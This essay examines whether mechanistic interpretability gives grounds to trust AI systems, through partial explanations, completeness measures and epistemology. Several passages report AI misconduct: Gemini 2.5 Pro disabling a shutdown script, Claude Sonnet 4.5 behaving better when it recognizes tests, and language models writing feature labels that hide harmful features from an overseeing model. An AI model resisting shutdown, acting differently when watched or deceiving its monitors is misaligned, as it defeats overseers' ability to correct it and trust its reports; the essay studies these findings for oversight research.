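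They suggested that people can see the parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Diagrams of a model's internals could easily have the same effect. When the doctor sees "ragged edge" connected by an arrow to "tumor", she may feel she understands the system, although she couldn't say how strong the connection is or what happens when a scar has a ragged edge. The remedy in the experiment was to make people explain. The doctor could write down her predictions for several new scans before she sees the system's answers.

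*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) provides some evidence on how ordinary users react to information about a model's internals. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. A randomly chosen group then saw a diagram of the chatbot's likely personality, with scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and hallucination (making things up). The researchers calculated these scores from the activations that the instructions produced in a small language model.

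People who saw the diagram trusted the chatbot more. They didn't revise their instructions more often, so the diagram doesn't seem to have led them to do more to improve the chatbot. Karny and colleagues also asked how well users thought they could predict unintended behavior, but emphasize the increase in trust as the benefit.

It is unclear whether the increase was justified. Participants' predictions differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze, which suggests that users could benefit from better information. But participants made those predictions before anyone saw the diagram, so the study can't show whether the diagram made them more accurate. The comparison also treats the scores as correct, though some were much more accurate than others. When the researchers tested the scores on instructions that asked for a trait at five different levels, the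 requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34 percent for hallucination. The diagram displayed all the scores the same way, so a user reassured by a low hallucination score was relying on the least accurate part of the diagram.

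## What partial explanations leave out

Now suppose the researchers' explanation is true. The ragged outline of the spot did raise the system's score for cancer, and the explanation passed every check for illusions. But the outline was one of several influences on the score, and the researchers couldn't identify the others. They have given the doctor a partial explanation, which describes part of the computation correctly and leaves out the rest. Almost every explanation of a large model is partial. The explanation of the modular addition network is nearly complete, but that network is tiny.

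The doctor needs to know whether the part the explanation leaves out could change the model's verdict. Researchers have several ways to measure how much is missing, but even a small omission can change the verdict.

### Measures of completeness

Unexplained variance is one measure of what an explanation leaves out. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) between 0.6 and 0.8, so they failed to reproduce 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. An NLA with a much higher FVE could still miss something important, because a rare feature contributes little variance.

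Suppose that an activation in the doctor's system contains only two features, which are unrelated and equally strong when present. "Ragged edge" is present in half of all scans and "old infection" in 2 percent. A feature that is present in a share p of cases contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the ragged edge and 0.0196 for the infection. An autoencoder that captured the ragged edge perfectly and missed the infection completely would have this FVE:

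1 − 0.0196 / (0.25 + 0.0196) ≈ 0.93

Researchers can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Without the part of the activations that the autoencoder missed, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

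Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it does a task without the rest of the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John handed the milk to" with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and replaced the output of the other heads with averages. The model still preferred the right name, 87 percent as strongly as before.

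The 87 percent score is an average over many sentences. A circuit that produced 130 percent of the normal preference on half the sentences and 44 percent on the other half would get the same score as one that produced 87 percent on every sentence. Joseph Miller and colleagues also found in 2024 that such scores can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to remove the rest of the model.

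Wang and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. If a circuit contains everything relevant, removing one of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. If the removal harms the whole model less, the model must have a backup outside the circuit. GPT-2 small does have heads that take over when others stop working. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, lists such self-repair among the obstacles to a full account of any large model.

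In attribution graphs, error nodes represent the part of the computation that the features don't explain. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of each node's input comes from identified features, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the output. They also calculate the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. This second score is usually lower because gaps accumulate from step to step. If each step in a chain of four gets 90 percent of its input from identified features, researchers can trace only about 66 percent of the influence back to the prompt (0.9⁴).

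A good score doesn't guarantee that anyone learns much from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues relied on their own judgment in reading their graphs and found about a quarter of them satisfying. They added that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A graph also explains only one token, and a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team argues that most methods in the field don't yet work for such models, partly because a model chooses each token with some randomness. An alternative is to study whole sentences. Researchers cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let the model finish it 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the model reaches the right answer 40 times without the sentence and 85 times with it, the sentence matters a lot. This method covers the whole chain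 of reasoning, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network at any step.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it measured progress badly. It tried to reduce the reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible.

### A component that decides one case in fifty

Suppose the researchers tell the doctor that her system judges spots by their outlines, but they missed a component that reverses the outline-based verdict when it detects signs of an old lung infection. If 20 of 1,000 scans show such signs, the explanation predicts the system's verdict correctly in the other 980. It is 98 percent accurate overall but wrong for all 20 scans with signs of infection. The doctor's patient once had tuberculosis, and if her scan shows signs of it, the explanation will predict the wrong verdict.

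Random checks might not reveal the problem. If the researchers compare the explanation with the system on 50 scans, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that they will find no disagreements. If they do find some, they should look at what those scans have in common before they report an average. Twenty disagreements that all involve old infections would point them to the missing component.

The 98 percent figure also depends on who the patients are. At a hospital where a fifth of the scans show an old infection, the same explanation would be right only 80 percent of the time. With a language model, users may even want it to fail, and someone who finds a rare kind of prompt that gets around its safeguards can keep using it.

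### Simplified models on new data

Dan Friedman and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem can arise with standard research tools. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested parentheses and completing computer code. They then simplified the networks using common methods for making activations easier to study, such as keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most, and compared each simplified network with the original.

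The simplified networks behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less well on new kinds of data, such as more deeply nested parentheses. Sometimes the original handled the new cases correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have made wrong predictions about the original. The mismatch probably arose because a direction can vary little on familiar data and still matter a lot when the data change.

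These networks were small, and the simplifications were cruder than a modern sparse autoencoder. But later work with sparse autoencoders also fell short of a similar hope. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than one built on raw activations, but it mostly didn't.

### The defense from idealization

One reply is that all scientific explanations simplify, which is part of what makes them useful. In *True Enough*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2017) calls the helpful falsehoods of science "felicitous". The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps people understand why the pressure rises when they pump up a bicycle tire, because the molecules' size and attraction make almost no difference there.

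In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher (2022) uses this idea to defend methods that explain a complex AI system using a simpler one. Critics say that these methods only rationalize the system's outputs, since the simpler system works in a completely different way. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent what they explain, but that scientists still gain real understanding from them.

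The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more practical objection in 2019. If a simplified model agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10 percent of cases. Rudin concluded that people can't trust such explanations, or the system they are supposed to explain.

Fleisher seems right that an explanation can be useful without being exactly true. Rudin's 10 percent would be harmless if people knew which 10 percent it was. The ideal gas law implies that steam never condenses, however cold it gets, so it can't predict when steam will turn to water. This doesn't bother physicists, because they know what the law omits and when that matters. Researchers who study a language model rarely know this about their explanations. They can measure how large an error node is and how much it affected one output, but they usually don't know what it represents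 or what would make it larger.

For a single answer, knowing the size may be enough. Suppose that on the doctor's scan the identified features favor cancer over scar by 5 points and everything else favors scar by 2. The system reports cancer, as it would have done from the identified features alone. On another patient's scan, the identified features favor cancer by only 1 point and everything else again favors scar by 2. Now the system reports scar, and the explanation predicts the wrong verdict, although it leaves out exactly as much as before. (The unexplained part has to include anything that influenced the identified features themselves, or the calculation will make the explanation look better than it is.)

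### What the explanation is for

How much an explanation can safely leave out depends on what people want to do with it. They may want to explain one answer, rule out one fault, or vouch for a model in general.

An explanation of one answer needs to cover only what affected that answer, and sometimes only a little of that. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of math problems. When warned that a shutdown would come before it finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like a drive for self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The researchers never looked at its activations and can't say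 how the network weighed one instruction against the other, but that hardly matters to someone who wanted to know whether the model was trying to survive.

Ruling out a fault takes more than finding one. If the doctor wants to know that her system doesn't rely on the scanner, the explanation can ignore most of the network but must include every path from the scanner traces to the verdict. Removing one "scanner" feature isn't enough if a second feature carries the same information. If researchers know what the traces look like, they might do better to change only those traces in the image, because that tests every path at once. They would then know whether the scanner affected this verdict, but not how.

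It is easier to show that a fault exists. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior on its existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 percent. Its researchers suspected that the model was recognizing the tests, so they compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The DeepMind team cites this as a case where partial understanding was enough, and here it overturned the 0 percent result. But 8 percent may not be the true rate, because the steering removed only part of the problem, and some other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the misbehavior.

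Vouching for a model in general requires the most complete explanation, because anything the explanation omits might matter in some future case. Random checks can't make up for the omissions if the faults are rare and serious. To be 95 percent confident that an explanation fails in fewer than one case in a million, researchers would have to check about 3 million random cases without finding a failure. Even then, they would learn little about inputs that someone had chosen to cause a failure.

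The Google DeepMind team thinks that interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. It therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means collecting evidence about why a model did one particular thing instead of trying to prove that the model is safe. Such evidence would help the doctor find out why the system misread a scan last week, but she would still have to decide how much to trust it on the next one.

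### Whether fuller understanding is attainable

If researchers could understand a whole model, they would not have to guess what their explanations leave out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that something close to this was within reach. He hoped for a kind of MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

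Amodei based this on recent progress with features and circuits, but he acknowledged that much work remained. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, they had found at most about 3 percent. He also worried that very powerful AI would arrive before the scan was ready.

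Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the modular addition network, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin the same year that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what models are thinking.

That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It cited self-repair, the persistent error of sparse autoencoders, and the growing complexity of models that reason at length and use tools. The team now chooses a concrete task, tries the simplest methods first, and judges an explanation by whether it helps with that task. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work, and describes it as one bet among several.

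*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, objects that judging methods by their scores on tasks will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't. If both compete on the same tasks, researchers will keep whichever methods improve the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict what a small change to a prompt will do. This seems right in principle, but it depends on which tasks researchers choose, because a steering method can change a model's behavior while its inventors have little idea why it works.

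In October 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published more optimistic evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons directly. The classic counterexample was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many took as evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes the confusing neurons in the model's last layer mainly to faults in its design, and reports that in better designs of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right about language models too, researchers won't need sparse autoencoders, and reconstruction error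 will no longer be an obstacle.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token.

- They set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. Its loss in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent.
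- AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- They removed a neuron and put in its place activity that a model had simulated from the description. In the cases where the neuron is most active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
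- The agents could write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The new texts are perhaps the most impressive result, because a description that only fit old examples would be unlikely to produce them. The 95 percent is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random text, but perhaps not from passages about Utah.

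The 2.9 percent increase in loss is an average, so it could hide large failures on rare tokens. Suppose the model's average loss was 2, measured with natural logarithms, and the whole increase fell on 2 percent of tokens. The average would rise by 0.058, so the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9, and the model would give the right token about an eighteenth of its previous probability. Nothing suggests that the damage is this concentrated, but the average doesn't rule it out. Tigges and colleagues looked for rare roles in individual neurons and found that most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the others. But they also describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Describing it only as a Colorado neuron would usually be right but would miss that second role.

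The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that these figures for how few neurons a model needs come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 percent for Qwen. But the number of neurons went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The number seems more important than the share for a person trying to follow a computation.

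The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another blogger, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire used and calls for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need an explanation to hold on these inputs, which are rare in ordinary text.

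Cammarata's essay had already drawn harsher reactions, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Goodfire's may be compatible, since they seem to measure different things. Researchers could know what most of a model's neurons respond to and still understand very little of how those neurons work together.

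Anthropic has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude models have taken part in incidents that include cyberattacks on real people and systems. Another is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

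This is closer to Amodei's goal than it may seem, because a scan can detect most problems without explaining everything else. Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use, using tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They could still be worth running, since they may catch something that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

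## Whether understanding is a separate ground for trust

Suppose the researchers' explanation of the doctor's system is true and leaves out nothing that mattered. The system judged the spot to be cancer because of its ragged outline, and the scanner played no part. A skeptic could accept this and still deny that the doctor has a new kind of reason to believe the verdict. The doctor may believe the explanation only because the researchers' methods have worked before, or approve of the mechanism only because she would have judged the spot the same way. If she can't follow the research, she may just be taking the researchers' word for it.

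### Reliability without understanding

People believe their eyes without knowing how the brain turns light into sight. Epistemologists called reliabilists generalize from such cases, holding that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies this view to AI under the name computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) had set out for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm produces true outputs most of the time.

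Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to give right answers over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so it isn't the same as a good track record. The evidence for it includes technical tests, how well the algorithm fits established science, and whether other researchers have debated and repeated the results. He draws a comparison with microscopes, which biologists trust because the makers followed the laws of optics, the users know what to look for, and other scientists can dispute what the users report.

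Durán's example of accuracy without reliability is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that if it were given a random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's photo as more likely to show a criminal about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that this gave no one a reason to believe its verdict on a stranger, because nothing known about crime connects criminality to the shape of a face.

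Durán also thinks that looking inside the network would not have helped, since it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This seems too quick. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington suspected that the network was detecting smiles, because the photos of convicted people came from the police and the others from the web. If an inspection had found that a smile feature was driving the verdicts, that would have been a strong reason to ignore them. This reasoning would not have been circular, because what people know about smiles doesn't come from the network. Durán allows something like this in a footnote.

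The best-known argument that people can trust a system without understanding it comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilizes mood. Theories have also often misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrences, but a series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that hospitals should judge a system by how accurate it is at a specific task, and that patients will suffer if hospitals accept lower accuracy to get systems they can explain.

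London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was correct for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use a model of who dies under current care to decide who needs care. If hospitals use a system only for the task they validated it for, nobody has to read its rules.

This is good advice, and it establishes that trust doesn't require understanding. But something can be a reason for belief without being a necessary one. The advice also assumes that people can tell when the task has changed, and the pneumonia researchers noticed the mismatch because they had read a rule. The change can be subtle. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched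 the judgments of local doctors. (The local doctors may sometimes have been the ones who were wrong.)

Doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which explained both why it eases pain and why it irritates the stomach. Chemists later used this knowledge to design painkillers that would be easier on the stomach. The new drugs did cause fewer ulcers, but one of them, Vioxx, also raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Knowing the mechanism had let chemists correctly predict fewer ulcers before any patient took the drugs, but that prediction didn't cover heart attacks.

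A different reply to London is that hospitals should care how often a doctor is right when she uses the system, which may not be how often the system is right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together. In the earlier example, the system was right on 94 percent of scans. The doctor was right and the system wrong on 5.4 percent, and the reverse was true on 9.4 percent. Suppose an explanation leads her to overrule the system in a third of the cases where she should, and in a tenth of the cases where she shouldn't:

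94% + (1/3 × 5.4%) − (1/10 × 9.4%) ≈ 94.9%

That is a small gain. But a hospital could discover it by counting how often doctors are right with and without explanations, so it would also be part of a track record.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to certify AI systems by testing their outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of explaining the outputs after the fact. They mainly criticize simplified explanations meant to reassure users. They still support technical analysis of what a model actually computes, so their proposal is less hostile to mechanistic interpretability than it first appears.

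### What a method's record can support

The skeptic can press the point about track records by asking why anyone should believe an attribution graph. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that methods for explaining a model earn acceptance as human experts do, by proving reliable. Experts' own explanations are often inaccurate. Oh cites work by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, who found that strong chess players who had spotted one solution said they were looking for a better one, while their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. People still believe such players about chess because they are usually right. If people believe inspection methods for the same reason, the doctor's new ground for trust seems to be a track record too.

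Trust based on understanding does rest on a track record, but the record is that of the method used to examine the system. The doctor's system has no record at the other hospital, but the method may have a good record on other networks, including ones in which someone had planted a shortcut and knew what the method ought to find. Archaeologists similarly test radiocarbon dating on wood whose age they know from tree rings, then use it on a bone that nobody has dated. Doctors trust biopsies because past ones proved right, and a new biopsy still gives them information about the patient in front of them.

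The doctor also relies on medicine's long experience that ragged outlines indicate cancer. Her evidence, like almost all evidence, therefore comes from past cases, but these are cases of other networks and of thousands of patients whose scans the system never processed. Without the explanation, she could not apply any of that experience to the system's verdict.

Something similar happened early in 2020, when a team led by Peter Richardson used software from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The software, which Durán describes, connects facts from biomedical research in a graph. The search led to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The software could have no track record on a disease that was only weeks old, but the researchers could read in the graph that baricitinib acts on two proteins that help viruses enter cells and on signals involved in inflammation.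 Those were good reasons to test the drug, though not to use it without a trial. In 2022, a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients found that it reduced deaths by about 13 percent. The software was also much easier to read than a neural network, because its designers built it from named facts.

A method's record on other models is weaker evidence when those models are unlike the one in question. Schuster and Boge add that real models usually have no known correct explanation to compare a method's results with. They propose checking for consistency instead, first whether each method explains similar cases consistently, and then whether different methods explain the same model in the same way. Agreement between methods isn't enough by itself, since they can all be wrong. Both checks are worth making, but a method that reported "outline" for every system would pass the first. Tests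 on networks whose rules the testers already know are harder to pass by accident.

Computational reliabilism can accommodate all this. If reliability is a propensity that extends to unseen cases, past answers are only one kind of evidence for it. In the microscope example, the laws of optics are another. A microscope's users don't need to know any optics, because the people who designed the lenses did. Nobody designed the corresponding parts of a neural network, so nobody will have that kind of evidence unless someone looks for it.

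### Mechanisms unlike our own

When the doctor learns that the system judges spots by their outlines, she may approve because she judges them the same way. The inspection has then shown her that the system shares one of her faculties, and her reason for trusting it is the one Foley and Zagzebski give, that people who trust themselves should trust others like them. If all approval worked this way, people could never recognize that a mechanism is sound unless they used it themselves.

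People can sometimes check a method they would never use themselves. Nobody adds by turning numbers into angles, as the modular addition network does, yet anyone who knows the trigonometry can confirm that the method works. That case is easy because it allows a proof, so chess is a better test. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its activations. The overlap is probably only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with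 only 50 to 65 percent. The deeper layers may lack these concepts, or may represent them in a form that is harder to read.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts AlphaZero has that people don't. They first checked that their method could recover concepts people had already labeled.

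1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the activations along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction, using as few numbers as possible, that separated the chosen line from the others at every step.
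3. They tested whether another player could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They dropped another 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both stages.

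Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts from examples. Each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
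|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players' scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four players, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

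In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so this apparent waste of time let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Another plan was based on the same concept, and a grandmaster described part of it as "not natural".

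So the players don't seem to have accepted these ideas because they recognized their own habits in them. They could have followed the moves and judged the final position, but the scores can't show that they did. A player could learn to predict AlphaZero's choices without seeing why they are good, and AlphaZero's record gave the players strong reason to assume that the choices were good.

The grandmasters did judge the final positions by their own standards and with their own faculties, as a defender of the similarity argument might point out. But so does someone who counts a system's past successes, since counting takes memory and arithmetic. Every ground for trust requires people to trust themselves to some extent, which doesn't imply that the system has to resemble them.

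Resemblance to human thought also depends on how someone describes the mechanism. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that a network has one true division into parts, noting that biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. Any club player would recognize AlphaZero's strategy of provoking a weakness and then exploiting it, but a description of its activations would match nothing that a person does. An explanation can also be faithful without describing anything humanlike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Their criteria for explanations in the field include being causal and falsifiable, but not resembling human thought.

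The similarity argument is stronger where people have no independent way to check an unfamiliar mechanism. In 2018, researchers at Google reported a network that could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known to be possible. Its accuracy was easy to confirm because the patients' sex was on record. But suppose the doctor's system relied on a texture in the lung that no radiologist has connected with cancer. She couldn't prove that the texture is a good sign, as she could prove that the addition method works, or play out the consequences, as in chess. Someone would have to follow patients with that texture and see how many turn out to have cancer. Until then, she would probably distrust the texture because it is unfamiliar, although it might be a better sign than the outline.

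### Taking the researchers' word

The doctor has never made an attribution graph. She believes the outline drove the verdict because researchers told her it did. Her trust in the system therefore seems to be trust in the researchers.

This confuses how the doctor learned something with what it gives her reason to believe. If an engineer tells you that the bolts on a bridge have rusted through, you have only the engineer's word for it, but your reason to stay off the bridge is the rust. Because the researchers told the doctor what the system relies on, she can also ask whether an old tuberculosis scar would have the same outline. She couldn't have done that if they had told her only that the system was trustworthy.

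The patient's daughter gets less from the same report. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child learns from a parent that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand it, because the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The daughter is in a similar position when she hears that the system looked at the outline. Unless someone explains what outlines have to do with cancer, her only reason to think the finding supports the verdict is that people she trusts think so. For her, and for most people most of the time, the skeptic is right that understanding reduces to testimony.

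This dependence is not a problem in itself. Hardwig's 99 physicists depended on one another in the same way, and Durán notes that people who build algorithms use modules that others coded, measurements that others calibrated and statistics that others validated. But findings about the inside of AI models are weaker testimony than a textbook result in physics. The field is young, and some of its explanations have turned out to be illusions. Much of the work on the most capable models comes from the companies that sell them, and outsiders usually can't repeat it because they don't have the weights. In Goldman's figures on drug trials, those sponsored by the manufacturer reached unfavorable conclusions less often, which is a reason for some caution here. A layperson who can't assess the methods can still ask whether anyone outside the company has reproduced the result.

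### AI models that interpret AI models

Researchers increasingly rely on other AI models to describe a model's internals. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of modified copies of the model it describes. Researchers have little choice, because a person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the largest substitute model for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about 250 working years to label them all.

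People who use one model to interpret another don't need a third model to check the interpreter, because they can test it on cases where they know the answer. The interpreter has to be good at a narrow task, not trustworthy in general. Airport staff test sniffer dogs in the same way. They don't understand how a dog identifies explosives, but they can hide packages and see whether it finds them. Trusting the interpreter would be circular if the only evidence for its reliability came from other models, which would themselves need to be checked.

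People can also check a sample of the work. If they examine 300 of the 30 million labels, chosen at random, and find that 15 are wrong, then probably between 3 and 8 percent of all the labels are wrong. The size of the collection makes almost no difference to this estimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this when two of them checked a sample of another model's judgments about NLA descriptions by hand. So far this is an ordinary division of labor, and it has the usual limits of spot checks. At 5 percent, 1.5 million labels would be wrong, and one of them might belong to the feature that determined the patient's diagnosis.

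The more serious difficulty is that AI workers are less independent of one another than people are. If two judging models each miss a fifth of the wrong labels independently, 4 percent get past both, but if the second model is a copy of the first, nearly 20 percent do. An NLA could share blind spots with the model it describes for the same reason, and it also makes false statements that don't come from shared blind spots.

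Unlike a sniffer dog, a language model that labels features might deliberately hide harmful ones. In 2025, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can write labels that conceal harmful features from an overseeing model and still score about as well as ordinary labels. The usual score would not catch such labels, and if the model under suspicion also wrote them, the case for trusting it would depend on already trusting it. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a labeling model from a different developer, planting features they know to be harmful, and having people check the labels that matter most to the conclusion as well as a random sample.

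### From the model to the world

Scientists often hope to learn from a model's internals how the world works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even if a network predicts a disease perfectly, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain feature, it doesn't follow that the feature plays a part in the disease. Scientists establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. They don't compare how the model works with how the disease works in either case.

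Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In one from 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right, because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. The explanations showed this faithfully, and swapping a marker changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the explanations showed the markers just like cloudy patches in the lung, so only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which were related to the infection. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

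Suppose a misleading feature, perhaps the way patients lie or stand for the X-ray, goes along with the disease in every population anyone can test. A network that used the patient's position would make the same predictions as one that used the lungs, so testing on more patients would never distinguish them. Testing on a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would, but someone would have to create that case on purpose, for instance by editing an image. To do that, they would already need to know which parts of the image belong to the disease.

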